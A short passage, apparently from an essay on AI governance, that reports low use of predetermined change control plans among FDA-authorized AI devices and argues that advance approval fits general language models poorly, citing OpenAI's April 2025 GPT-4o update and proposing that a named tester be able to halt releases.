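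So far, few manufacturers have used these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that researchers found them in only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and could not identify why manufacturers weren't using the plans more. The figures don't show whether devices with plans were safer or improved faster.

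Advance approval is also harder to justify for a general language model. OpenAI had a release procedure in April 2025, and a board that had approved that procedure in advance would have let the GPT-4o update through. For a product like the repair assistant, the plan should limit updates to the maintenance questions the tests cover and give a named tester the authority to stop a release, even when every measured result is good.
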